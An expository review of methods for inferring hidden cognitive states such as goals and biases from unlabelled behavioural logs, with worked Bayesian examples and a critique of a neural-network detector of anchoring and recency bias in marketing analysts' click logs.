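# Inferring hidden cognitive states from behavioural logs without labels: methods, assumptions and limits

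## From recorded actions to unrecorded states

A behavioural log is a time-stamped record of a person's actions on a computer system, such as clicks, queries, ratings or screen visits. A hidden cognitive state is a mental condition that affects those actions but does not appear in the log, such as a goal, a belief, attention, confusion or a bias. Inferring hidden states means estimating them from the recorded actions. Search engines, online shops, film recommenders and AI assistants all depend on such estimates, even where their designers never describe them that way. For example, a service that recommends films based on what a person has watched treats watching a film as a sign of liking it.

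Much of machine learning relies on labelled examples. Here, a label is a recorded judgement, by the person or an annotator, of which hidden state was present. Behavioural logs almost never contain labels, so in practice researchers use a psychological assumption to connect actions with states. The methods differ mainly in which assumption they make.

### What a log contains and what it omits

These are five invented lines from the log of a search engine:

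```
2026-03-04 09:14:02   session 7731   QUERY    "knee pain after running"
2026-03-04 09:14:09   session 7731   CLICK    result 1
2026-03-04 09:14:17   session 7731   RETURN   results page
2026-03-04 09:14:31   session 7731   QUERY    "runner's knee exercises"
2026-03-04 09:14:40   session 7731   CLICK    result 3
```

In *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*, Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013) advise web services to record at least the time of each event, its session, its type and details, and any experimental condition. The invented lines include all of these except an experimental condition. They show that someone searched for knee pain, opened the top result, came back after eight seconds, searched again in different words, opened the third result and did nothing more.

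At least two explanations fit the recorded actions. The person may have given up on the first page because it was dense with medical terms, or its opening line may have named the condition, "runner's knee", which was all the person needed to ask a better question.

The log omits most of what would decide between them, including what was on the screen. Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, used a well-known 2006 log of AOL searches. Their version included the pages people clicked on but not the results pages where the links had appeared. This matters because a choice is informative only in relation to the alternatives. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) base their whole method on this point in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, give an example from pensions. People save more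 when the deductions come out of future pay rises than when they come out of present income. An algorithm given only the amounts would infer from the first scheme that people like to save and from the second that they do not.

A search log does not record what a person noticed. Someone who clicks on result 3 may have read and rejected the first two, or may never have looked at them. The log also does not record whether the person found what they needed. Dumais and colleagues point out that a person who leaves a results page without clicking may have found nothing useful, or may have read the answer on the page itself. The reason for an action is also missing. People sometimes switch to image search by accident and keep typing queries, believing they are searching the whole web, and their queries look like anyone else's.

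Even the record of actions can be incomplete. When a user goes back to a page the browser has already stored, the server may receive no request, so three page visits can leave only two events. The RETURN line above could easily be missing from the search company's server log.

Better recording solves part of this problem: software can save what is on the screen automatically, but shoppers have to be asked for their reasons. In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave Amazon shoppers a browser extension that saved the page's code and a screenshot with each action and, at random moments, asked them to explain what they had just done. Over four weeks, the extension collected 28,904 actions from 51 people and 604 explanations, about one for every 48 actions. Several earlier large shopping datasets, including Amazon-M2, Taobao and YOOCHOOSE, contain neither the pages nor any reasons for the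 actions.

### Why labels are scarce

One way to get labels is to have an annotator read the log and judge what the person was thinking, but the annotator then has no more information than the model. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how much an outsider can infer from a record of choices. Participants chose 100 times between two homes, or two films, that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Observers, paid for accuracy, studied one participant's choices and tried to estimate that participant's weights. The researchers compared both sets of reports with the weights that a statistical model estimated from the choices. Participants' own reports correlated with the model's estimates at 0.80 on average for homes and 0.57 for films, and the observers'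 correlations were lower by 0.17 and 0.25. These observers had a much better record than most logs provide, since the experimenters had controlled every attribute of every option.

Emotions are even harder to infer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels that 123 people gave to 729 of their own social media posts with labels from strangers and five language models. Agreement with people's own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models did better than the strangers on most emotions. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against people's reports of their own feelings. The models could not predict how activated people felt (agreement near 0). They predicted moderately well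 how pleasant the feeling was (about 0.3), and this agreement rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content mattered personally to the speaker. There is little reason to expect annotators of click logs to do better, because people write and speak partly to express something, but they don't click on search results to express confusion.

The alternative is to ask people directly, which works for some states. Dumais and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which a pop-up window asked searchers why they had just typed a query. The answers led to a classification of searches into those for a particular site, those for information and those meant to complete a transaction. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings of films they have not yet seen better than recommender systems do. People's reports of the reasons for a choice are less dependable. According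 to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights people report and the weights their choices reveal typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70, so the 0.80 for homes is unusually high.

Cognitive biases, which are systematic, consistent deviations of judgement or action from a stated norm, are difficult to label. In *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs*, Sinha, Asija and colleagues (2022) assume that people do not know when they are biased. If so, asking them produces no usable label. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues observe in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* that researchers often make this assumption but have seldom examined it directly. Even if people have some awareness of their biases, they tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, which is a reason to distrust their answers.

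Labels are also difficult to collect. Sinha and colleagues judge that no reasonably large set of annotations covering the many known biases exists, and that one probably never will. Zerhoudi and Granitzer had three doctoral students label 500 sessions by hand, but their published collection covers 50,000, so language models did nearly all of the labelling. Asking people questions during a task can also change how they carry on with it.

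### The inference as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the general form of the inference:

p(state | action) ∝ p(action | state) × p(state)

The left side is the probability of a hidden state given the recorded action, which is what the researcher wants to know. On the right, the likelihood, p(action | state), is how often people in that state take that action. The prior, p(state), is how common the state is before anyone looks at the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the researcher multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every candidate state, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

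In the invented log, a searcher returns to the results after eight seconds. Two analysts assume that a searcher who has just opened a page is either confused or satisfied, and that confused searchers return within ten seconds with probability 0.6 and satisfied searchers with probability 0.3. The first analyst thinks that one searcher in five is confused, so she calculates the probability of confusion as (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 1/3. The second thinks that half of all searchers are confused, and the same calculation gives him 2/3. The first therefore concludes that the searcher was probably satisfied, and the second that the searcher was probably confused. The recorded return doubles the odds of confusion, because 0.6 is twice 0.3, but the result also depends on the odds each analyst assumed beforehand.

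More data can settle this disagreement if the two return rates are right. The first analyst would then expect a quick return after 36 percent of opened pages and the second after 45 percent, and a count over a million sessions would show which is closer. But the return rates are also assumptions, because without labels nobody has counted confused and satisfied searchers separately.

Suppose 36 percent of sessions contain a quick return. This would happen if 20 percent of the population were confused and the return rates were 0.6 for confused people and 0.3 for everyone else. It would also happen if half were confused and the rates were 0.42 and 0.30, because 0.21 + 0.15 is also 0.36. The probability that a quick return means confusion is 1/3 in the first population and 7/12, or about 0.58, in the second. If each session supplies only one such yes-or-no event, no number of sessions is enough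 to distinguish the two populations.

Statisticians call two explanations *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same distribution of recorded data. A quantity is *identifiable* if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The share of confused searchers is identifiable if the analyst fixes both return rates, but not if the analyst leaves them open. A larger log reduces sampling error, but it does not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

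Recording several page visits per searcher can change the answer. If each searcher stays in one state while opening three or more pages, and each return depends only on that state, the pattern of repeated returns determines two groups of searchers, their sizes and their return rates. The result is one group that returns often and another that seldom does. Calling the first group "confused" is still a psychological claim, and a doubtful one, because people who skim quickly and well also return often.

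### Inversion problems

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that much of applied machine learning has this difficulty but obscures it. They distinguish pure prediction problems, where the only goal is to forecast behaviour, from inversion problems, where the goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure. Inferring that state requires working backwards from the behaviour.

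They compare the problem to sonar. The commander of a submerged submarine cannot see out and has only a list of the times sound took to travel to an object and back. Physics gives the speed of sound in water at a given temperature, pressure and salinity, which lets the commander convert those times into distances. In Bayes' rule, physics supplies the likelihood. Inferring mental states from clicks requires a comparable theory of how those states produce actions. Clicks, unlike echo times, can misleadingly seem interpretable without any theory.

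The article's main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has kept it in check by buying only a few small bags. The bags are always empty soon after they arrive, so the pantry orders large ones, and then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and is no longer sure the pantry is worth having.

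Ten more years of records would improve the pantry's forecasts but would not show whether someone ate a bag with pleasure or regret, because the bag is empty either way. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point with baseball. A robot umpire trained on human umpires' calls would learn the strike zone they actually enforce, a squat oval, rather than the rectangle in the rule book, and training it on more calls would only make the oval more exact. In baseball, researchers could detect the error by checking the rule book, but they have no such standard for the pantry.

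The argument's scope depends on what counts as a "real" preference. Kleinberg and colleagues mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) formalises a similar idea with two utility functions, one for a user's true preferences and one for the user's actual choices. Someone who thinks the impulse to eat Doritos is as much a person's own as the wish to stop will not accept that the first function should take priority. The claim that inversion problems may outnumber pure prediction problems is also weaker than the rest of the argument, because it relies on how easily the four researchers could think of examples. An audit of Facebook's feed, which compared the ranking of posts with what users said they wanted to see, is stronger evidence for their argument.

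In 2023 they knew of no formal techniques that combined psychology and machine learning to solve inversion problems, and they described ways of doing so for each individual person as "entirely lacking". They did count some narrower techniques as successes, such as the correction search engines make for position bias, people's tendency to click on whatever ranks high. They also proposed surveying a small sample of users about what they want, learning how behaviour relates to the answers, and applying the result to the full log. They accepted that inversion will sometimes yield only a range of possible states.

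*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this complaint to AI assistants, citing the inversion problem to explain why assistants that track what users do still miss why they do it. In one example, a user's juggling of administrative tasks suggests a habit of taking on too much if the user has also volunteered for extra lab duties, but procrastination if urgent work is piling up unfinished.

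### Four substitutes for labels

Researchers who work without labels have mostly relied on one of four things to fill the gap.

One method measures deviations from a norm of unbiased behaviour. Sinha and colleagues looked for biases toward early or recent actions among marketing analysts who used a web platform. They estimated the pattern of actions common to everyone doing a task and treated an individual's consistent departure from it as possible evidence of bias. The method needs no annotator, but it assumes that the common pattern fairly represents what an unbiased analyst would do.

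A click model supplies the likelihood by describing how clicks arise. In a simple version, the probability that a person looks at an item depends on its place on the page, and they click only if they look at it and want it. With enough clicks on the same items in different places, such a model can begin to separate looking from wanting.

Researchers who model planning assume that people choose actions that serve their goals, given what they believe. In inverse planning, the researcher searches for the goals and beliefs under which the recorded actions would make sense. Chen and colleagues apply the same premise to web browsing, assuming that a user's beliefs and the options the user perceived explain what the user did.

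Chen and colleagues, however, replace the calculations of inverse planning with the fourth substitute, a language model's knowledge of people. Their system prompts a language model with a description of the page and the action to generate beliefs that would explain the action. It does not specify a likelihood or compute a posterior probability, so what the language model learned about human motives from its training text has to serve as both likelihood and prior. Zerhoudi and Granitzer used language models in a similar role to attach more than 530,000 cognitive labels to logged actions. For *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), a language model wrote a reason for each of 230,965 actions by online shoppers. These reasons take the place of labels in the dataset, although no shopper gave them.

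## What makes a pattern of actions a bias

Finding cognitive biases in an unlabelled log requires a definition of bias that applies to actions alone. Sinha and colleagues base theirs on two principles, which take the place of labels. Under the deviation principle, a bias is a systematic, predictable departure from a norm, the standard of unbiased behaviour. The consistency principle adds that the departure must recur, because anyone can depart from a norm once by accident.

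Neither principle specifies the norm. Researchers have used at least five, and the same person can be biased by one and unbiased by another.

### Where the principles come from

Sinha and colleagues take both principles from a psychology review, *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases* (Hilbert, 2012), which explains the need for consistency with an example about investors. If investors' mistakes were random, some would overestimate a risk and others would underestimate it. The errors would cancel out, and the market would behave as though every investor were rational. Biases do not cancel out, because most people in a given situation err in the same direction.

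The idea goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which argued that people judge probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually work but lead to "systematic and predictable errors". They compared this to judging distance by eye. People rely partly on how sharp an object looks, so they tend to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days, and the direction of the error can be predicted from the weather.

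Evolutionary psychologists still saw bias as a systematic departure but questioned whether it is a fault. Martie Haselton and colleagues regard many biases as design features of the mind that natural selection favoured, according to *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a review of 127 studies of people using computers.

Applying the principles to log analysis changed them in two ways. First, Tversky and Kahneman compared judgements with the truth or with probability theory, whereas Sinha and colleagues compare actions with other people's actions. Second, laboratory researchers usually show consistency across people, by finding that most participants err in the same direction, but Sinha and colleagues want to detect bias in one individual, so they look for consistency across that person's visits.

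### Five norms

**Logic and probability.** In the 1960s, psychologists tested people's reasoning with bags of coloured chips. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes the usual design. One bag holds 60 percent red chips and 40 percent blue, and the other holds the reverse. Participants see chips drawn from one bag and estimate the probability that it is the mostly red one. If the bags were equally likely at the start, eight red chips and four blue ones give odds of (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84. Participants typically adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism.

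This norm is exact because the experimenters filled the bags. In a search log, nobody knows how strongly each page supports a conclusion, and the log does not record how strongly the searcher believes that conclusion. Even in the laboratory, participants underestimated how informative the samples were, and the measured bias was smaller when researchers put participants' own estimates into Bayes' rule instead of the true probabilities.

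In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, White (2013) used a survey, human-labelled search results and a large log analysis to study how people use search engines to answer yes-or-no health questions. Searchers favoured positive answers, but this alone would not be a bias if most of the true answers were positive. White therefore used consensus answers from physicians as an external standard of truth, and found that searchers favoured "yes" more than those answers warranted. About half of the answers that searchers settled on were wrong.

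The physicians' answers are labels, although they describe the questions rather than the searchers' minds. They are expensive to collect, and many tasks have no agreed answer. White also found that the search engine's results strongly favoured one side, usually the positive one, regardless of the correct answer, so part of the skew in people's clicks may have come from the results they were shown.

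**Even coverage.** Wall, Blaha and colleagues, in *Warning, Bias May Occur*, proposed six measures for software that lets analysts explore data on screen. One of them, attribute coverage, compares the range of values an analyst has looked at with the range that random browsing would reach. For one attribute, such as the colour of a suspect's car, it is:

b = 1 − min(κ / κ̂, 1), where κ̂ = Q × [1 − (1 − 1/Q)ᵏ]

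Q is the number of values the attribute can take, k is the number of interactions so far, and κ is the number of different values the analyst has visited. κ̂ is the number expected if every interaction is equally likely to land on any value. A score of 0 means the analyst has covered at least as many values as random browsing would, and a score near 1 means far fewer.

A companion measure compares the share of an analyst's interactions that involve one kind of item with that kind's share of the candidates. If 75 percent of the interactions are with black cars but only 15 percent of the candidate cars are black, the score is high.

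Wall and colleagues call the assumption of even browsing naive and intend it as a starting point. They also warn that no score corresponds to one particular bias, and that an expert who goes straight to the relevant evidence may look like a biased analyst. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) point out that people may spend a long time on opposing views to criticise them, so equal reading time does not show an open mind.

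Sinha and colleagues use the average user as the norm, which requires only the log. Social psychologists once took a similar approach to judgements of character, where the truth is hard to establish. As Hahn and Harris recount, they asked members of a group to rate one another and treated agreement as accuracy. In the 1950s, Lee Cronbach and N. L. Gage showed how difficult these ratings were to interpret, and such research largely stopped.

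Under the norm of **the person's own considered judgement**, an action is biased if the person would reject it after thinking it over. Wall and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with this norm using an imaginary car buyer, Sofia. When software shows her that she has concentrated on cheap cars, she replies that she is on a budget. When it shows an imbalance between SUVs and other cars, she replies that she wants good fuel economy. She then examines some cars she had skipped, discovers that her belief about SUVs was wrong, and puts two of them on her list for a test drive. She sincerely endorsed her earlier choices until she learned more, so a researcher who adopts this norm must decide how much the person has to know before the judgement counts as considered.

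### One analyst under four norms

Suppose an analyst, Maya, reports each month which of her company's ten sales regions is losing customers fastest. In January, she studies four regions. In every later month, she opens 20 customer records, all from those four regions.

Under the even-coverage norm, 20 random choices among ten regions would reach 8.8 regions on average. Maya reaches four, so her score is 1 − 4/8.8, or about 0.54. Her colleagues who write the same report also open those four regions, because the software lists them first, so she does not deviate from the average user. A year-end audit shows that she named the right region in eleven of twelve months. When Maya sees her log, she says she had meant to check all ten regions by the spring and forgot.

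| Norm | What the researcher needs besides Maya's log | Is Maya biased? |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage | A list of the regions | Yes |
| Average user | Her colleagues' logs | No |
| External truth | The audit | Not in her answers |
| Considered judgement | An interview with Maya | Yes |

The consistency principle cannot settle the matter, since she did the same thing every month.

The answers can also change while Maya's behaviour stays the same. If the company rearranged the list and her colleagues began to check eight regions, she would deviate from the average user. If customers began to leave a region she never opens, her reports would become wrong. A researcher would learn nothing new about Maya's mind from either change.

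### Two meanings of anchoring

In psychology, anchoring bias means adjusting too little from an initial value. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent for the group that saw 10 and 45 percent for the group that saw 65.

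The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so the two groups should have given similar answers. Each group served as a control for the other, so the experimenters could attribute the 20-point gap to the wheel without knowing the true percentage.

Sinha and colleagues define anchoring as relying too much on one's actions in the earliest periods instead of learning from the recent past, and recency bias as relying too much on recent actions instead of learning from earlier ones. Both definitions keep the idea that a starting point can have too much influence, but they lack most of what made the wheel experiment convincing.

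Analysts choose their own first actions, usually for a reason. An analyst who found a good procedure in her first week should still be using it in her tenth, whereas nobody has a reason to repeat a number from a wheel. The log also has no comparison group that started differently by chance. Later actions may resemble early ones, but both could result from the analyst's training or assigned duties. Participants in the wheel experiment were also adjusting towards a true percentage. A sequence of clicks has no such target, so it is unclear how much adjustment would have been enough.

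Sinha and colleagues checked whether their definitions matched how nine experienced marketing analysts understood the words. They showed the analysts graphs of how strongly past visits influenced the current one. Eight of the nine chose "recency" for the graph in which recent visits counted most. For the graph in which early visits counted most, four chose "anchoring", one chose neither bias, two could not tell and two did not answer. The researchers regard this as support for both definitions, but the support for anchoring is weak, since fewer than half of the analysts chose the word even though it was one of only four options. Even full agreement among the analysts would show only that the name seems natural, not that the mental process is the one Tversky and Kahneman studied.

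Other experiments come closer to testing whether early information has too much influence on a sequence of judgements. In some of the chip experiments, participants saw equal evidence for and against a belief. The norm is clear in this case, since such evidence should leave the belief unchanged, but participants' beliefs did not always return to where they had started. Psychologists call this the inertia effect.

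In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz measured people's beliefs about medical treatments before, during and after searching, and used the Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials, as the truth. They report evidence of confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports existing beliefs, and of anchoring and adjustment, where the starting point was a belief they had measured rather than just an early click. A related study of yes-or-no medical questions, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, reports that searching changed people's beliefs only slightly. Whether that is too little depends on how far people should trust the results. If a search engine favours "yes" whatever the truth, a searcher who hardly responds to it may be behaving sensibly.

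In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) randomly assigned 1,321 people to different arrangements of search results on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. They asked for people's attitudes before the session and after each of three queries. Most of the change in attitudes came with the first query. This could mean that people gave too much weight to first impressions, but people who updated perfectly by Bayes' rule would also change most at the beginning if the later pages mostly repeated the earlier ones.

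The log-based definition therefore does not yet justify the name "anchoring". "Reliance on early actions" would describe what it measures without implying a cause. A company could test for anchoring by giving new analysts randomly chosen starting templates, all equally good. If analysts still followed their own template months later, after better ones had become available, the arbitrary starting point would be influencing their choices, as the wheel did. The company would still need to rule out habit, which can produce the same persistence.

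### Hard cases for the two principles

An average-user norm can detect only the ways in which people differ, so it misses a bias that everybody has. If all analysts on a platform rely too much on their first few visits, that reliance becomes part of the average, and nobody deviates from it. Most of Hilbert's investors misjudge a risk in the same direction, so an average-user norm would make their error the standard and classify the few who judged correctly as biased. The biases that made Tversky and Kahneman's work famous are largely of this shared kind.

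The deviation principle also has trouble with departures that improve on the norm. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and Hahn and Harris explain why a biased estimate can nevertheless be the better one:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Estimates that lean in a predictable direction can be more accurate than unbiased ones. Suppose an analyst asks five customers whether they will renew a contract, and the true share of all customers who will is 0.4. The share of her sample who say yes is an unbiased estimate, with a mean squared error of 0.048. She could instead add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" before dividing, which is the estimate Bayes' rule gives if she starts with no idea of the share. This pulls every estimate towards one half, so it is biased, but it also varies less from sample to sample, and its mean squared error is only about 0.025.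 Leaning towards the middle improves accuracy for most true shares, but not for those close to 0 or 1.

Mistakes with unequal consequences can have a similar effect. If checking a dataset for errors takes ten minutes and missing an error wastes ten hours, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 60. If each dataset has a 5 percent chance of containing an error, an analyst who checks them all will find nothing about 19 times out of 20. Her log may look like compulsive worry, but the checks save her time on average. Hahn and Harris mention an evolutionary version of this argument, error management theory, which holds that some biases are adaptations to mistakes with unequal consequences.

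An analyst's assignment can cause the deviation. Wall and colleagues imagine a supervisor who tells one analyst to investigate only the female suspects and another to investigate only the male ones. The even-coverage norm would flag both. Under the consistency principle, the analysts would look more biased the more faithfully they followed their instructions, because their deviations would be more consistent. Wall and colleagues propose changing the baseline to suit the assignment, which requires giving the software information about the assignment. Sinha and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing people on one type of task, but two analysts doing the same type of task may have managers who want different things.

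Random error can itself produce consistent deviations, which blurs the contrast between bias and random error that the consistency principle also assumes. Hilbert's main argument is that noise in memory is enough to produce eight well-known biases. For example, a person might remember each of a series of yes-or-no events correctly 90 percent of the time and reverse the rest. If 95 percent of the events are "yes", this person will remember 86 percent as "yes" (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). If 5 percent are "yes", the person will remember 14 percent. The individual errors are random and favour neither answer, but they consistently move estimates of extreme frequencies towards the middle.

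*Noise and Bias*, the abstract of a 2026 talk on economic decisions, raises the same possibility about other well-known anomalies. It proposes that people mix imprecise attempts to choose the best option with simpler shortcuts. If either explanation is right, a stable deviation in a log does not show that the person favours one side.

Consistency over time is also a weaker test than psychologists have sometimes demanded. According to Hahn and Harris, anyone who claims that people have a harmful bias should show that they are wrong on average, that the error persists across a broad range of conditions, and that it leaves them worse off. They illustrate the need for a broad range with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. People who neglect the base rate take a positive test for a rare disease too seriously and seem to jump to conclusions, but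 when a condition is very common, the same neglect makes them too hesitant. A researcher who studied only one of these cases would name the wrong bias. Repeated visits by one analyst for one kind of task have the same weakness, because they can show that a deviation lasts but not how it would change under other conditions.

### Whether a bias can be a sound response

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that researchers judge people by the wrong norm and so call them biased. Boonprakong and colleagues summarise his position as being that there is not always a norm of rationality to violate, and that heuristics can help people make decisions that are both fast and rational.

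People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is logically impossible. One leading explanation is that they average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. If one event has a probability of 0.8 and an independent one has a probability of 0.3, the probability of both is 0.24, but averaging gives 0.55. Hahn and Harris describe simulations suggesting that averaging can still perform about as well as multiplying when people know the separate probabilities only roughly, because multiplying compounds the errors while averaging dampens them.

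Defenders of the research on biases can accept this and still call the answer wrong. Kahneman and Tversky studied errors to find out how the mind works, as others study optical illusions, and an illusion is still an error even though eyesight is generally good. Hahn and Harris think the two sides are closer than they sound, since one emphasises that heuristics sometimes fail and the other that they usually succeed. The two sides disagree mainly about what to evaluate. Gigerenzer evaluates a rule over all the situations in which people use it, while Kahneman and Tversky evaluate the answer to a particular problem.

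Researchers also disagree about how much these errors matter. Hahn and Harris argue that many laboratory violations do almost no harm, because the options were nearly equal in value. As an example of serious harm, Wall and colleagues cite the 2004 Madrid train bombings, after which confirmation bias among forensic analysts contributed to the arrest of an innocent man. A log-based detector that reports only a deviation cannot distinguish a harmful bias from a harmless one.

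In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues defend anchoring as resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort. In their model, a person starts from an initial guess and improves it by adjusting it repeatedly. Each adjustment takes time, and later ones tend to help less, so it is rational to stop before the influence of the starting point has disappeared.

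In a simplified example, an initial guess is 40 units too low and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The person loses one point for each unit of error left at the end and three points for each adjustment. The first three adjustments are worth making because they reduce the error by 20, 10 and 5 units. The fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so the person should stop while still 5 units too low. If each adjustment lost the person six points, they should stop at 10 units too low. The model therefore predicts more anchoring when the penalty for time is higher and less when the penalty for error is higher. In companion experiments, Lieder and colleagues varied the two penalties separately and found both effects.

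This account explains the wheel-of-fortune result less well. Tversky and Kahneman found that offering some participants payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The model also gives a better explanation of why people stop adjusting than of why they start from a number they know to be random. Starting from numbers mentioned in conversation may be a good general policy, since they are usually informative, but these participants had watched the wheel spin. Researchers can also make almost any remaining error look optimal by assuming a high enough penalty for thinking, so the account is testable only where they measure or control that penalty, as Lieder and colleagues did.

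Click logs seldom show how long a new procedure would take to learn. Suppose one would take an analyst two hours to learn and save her one minute per visit. She would need 120 visits to recover the time. The analysts Sinha and colleagues assessed made between 10 and 82 visits in a little over two months. An analyst who expected to make only 60 more would lose an hour by switching, so she should keep using the procedure she learned first. The detector would count the resulting reliance on early actions in her log as anchoring.

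## Detecting anchoring and recency in analysts' click logs

Sinha and colleagues applied the principles of deviation and consistency to a real log. They trained a neural network to predict what a marketing analyst would do on the next visit to a web platform, then examined how heavily it weighted each of the analyst's previous visits. They counted it as anchoring bias if earlier visits had more weight than the norm for all users, and as recency bias if later visits did. By this measure, 79 percent of the analysts showed anchoring and 12 percent showed recency.

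Besides a fair norm, the method relies on two assumptions in place of labels. The weights must measure how much each visit affects the network's predictions, and the visits that affect the predictions must be the ones that influenced the analyst.

### The log and the task

The log records clicks from about 1,050 analysts in 33 categories of action. Sinha and colleagues studied the platform's most popular task, in which an analyst defines a segment, a group of customers with something in common, such as people who filled a basket and left. From each visit they took the action that creates the segment and the ten actions on either side of it, 21 in all.

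Verdicts on individual analysts require a long history of visits, so they cover only 244 analysts, who each made between 10 and 82 visits. The researchers cut each history into overlapping windows of six visits. The network uses visits 1 to 6 to predict visit 7, then visits 2 to 7 to predict visit 8, and so on. An analyst with 20 visits therefore has 14 windows.

### How the network weights past visits

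The model is a hierarchical attention network, which processes the actions within each visit and then the visits within each window. At both levels it uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. Engineers call this summary a hidden state, but the term doesn't refer to a person's mental state.

At the action level, the network combines the running summaries from one visit into a single description of that visit:

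cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ

Here hᵢⱼ is the running summary at action j of visit i. The network computes the attention weight αᵢⱼ, which sets how much that summary counts. Attention weights do not measure human attention.

At the visit level, a second LSTM takes in the six descriptions in order, and the network combines its running summaries in the same way:

c′ = α′₁h′₁ + α′₂h′₂ + … + α′₆h′₆

The bias detector uses only these six weights. The network gives each visit a score s and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

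α′ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

With only three visits and scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The last part of the network, the decoder, predicts the 21 actions of visit 7 one at a time. For each action, it calculates a probability for every category from c′ and from the actions that came before it in visit 7. Training adjusts the whole network to make the analyst's actual actions more probable, by reducing this quantity:

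loss = −Σⱼ log p(action j of visit 7 | visits 1 to 6, earlier actions of visit 7)

### From weights to a verdict

Training has three stages. In common training, the network learns from the roughly 800 analysts outside the group of 244 and from 20 percent of the data on each analyst inside it. The resulting visit weights are the norm. Personalised training then adapts the network to each of the 244 analysts, using 50 percent of that person's data. Extended personalised training uses the remaining 30 percent to test whether the person's pattern persists.

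The deviation for each visit is the analyst's weight minus the common weight. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common weight | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Analyst's weight | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Deviation | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The deviations fall by about 0.017 per visit, which is a sign of anchoring under this method. This analyst's weights still rise from visit 1 to visit 6, so the most recent visit counts most. "Anchoring" here means only that the weights lean less towards recent visits than the norm does.

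To make the final classification, Sinha and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each analyst, estimating how the deviation changes with a visit's position in the window while allowing for changes from one window to the next. They counted a significant downward slope as anchoring and a significant upward slope as recency. Of the 244 analysts, 192 met the criterion for anchoring and 29 met the one for recency. Results for the other 23 were inconclusive, which, as the researchers point out, does not mean those analysts were unbiased.

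No published critique of the study seems to exist. Except where another source is cited, the objections below come from analysing the design that Sinha and colleagues describe.

### Fewer inconclusive verdicts

Without labels, the researchers could not calculate an error rate, so they compared their network with a simpler detector. The simpler detector counts how often each category of action occurs in a visit, ignoring the order. It then measures the distance between the counts for each earlier visit and those for the visit that follows the window, and looks for a trend in these distances. Its results were inconclusive for 68 to 72 percent of analysts, depending on the window size, against 9 percent for the network. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the network "considerably outperforms" the simpler method.

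That conclusion does not follow, because the comparison measures how often each method classifies an analyst, not whether the classification is correct. A detector that chose at random between anchoring and recency would also have no inconclusive cases.

The simpler detector was also a weak baseline. As described in the paper, it fits a trend to only six distances in a six-visit window, while the network's regression pools deviations from many windows. The simpler detector would therefore reach significance less often even if it measured the same thing equally well.

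Its distance measure, the Wasserstein distance, is also a problem because it compares cumulative frequencies and so depends on the order in which the categories are listed. Suppose one visit consists entirely of filtering data and another entirely of exporting it. The distance between them is 1 if the two categories are next to each other in the list of 33, but 32 if they are at opposite ends. Unless the order is meaningful, much of the variation in the distances is noise.

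The published rule for naming the bias also appears to be backwards. It treats a downward trend in the distances as anchoring, but a downward trend means the later visits are more like the next one, which should indicate recency. Correcting this would swap the two labels without changing the number of inconclusive cases.

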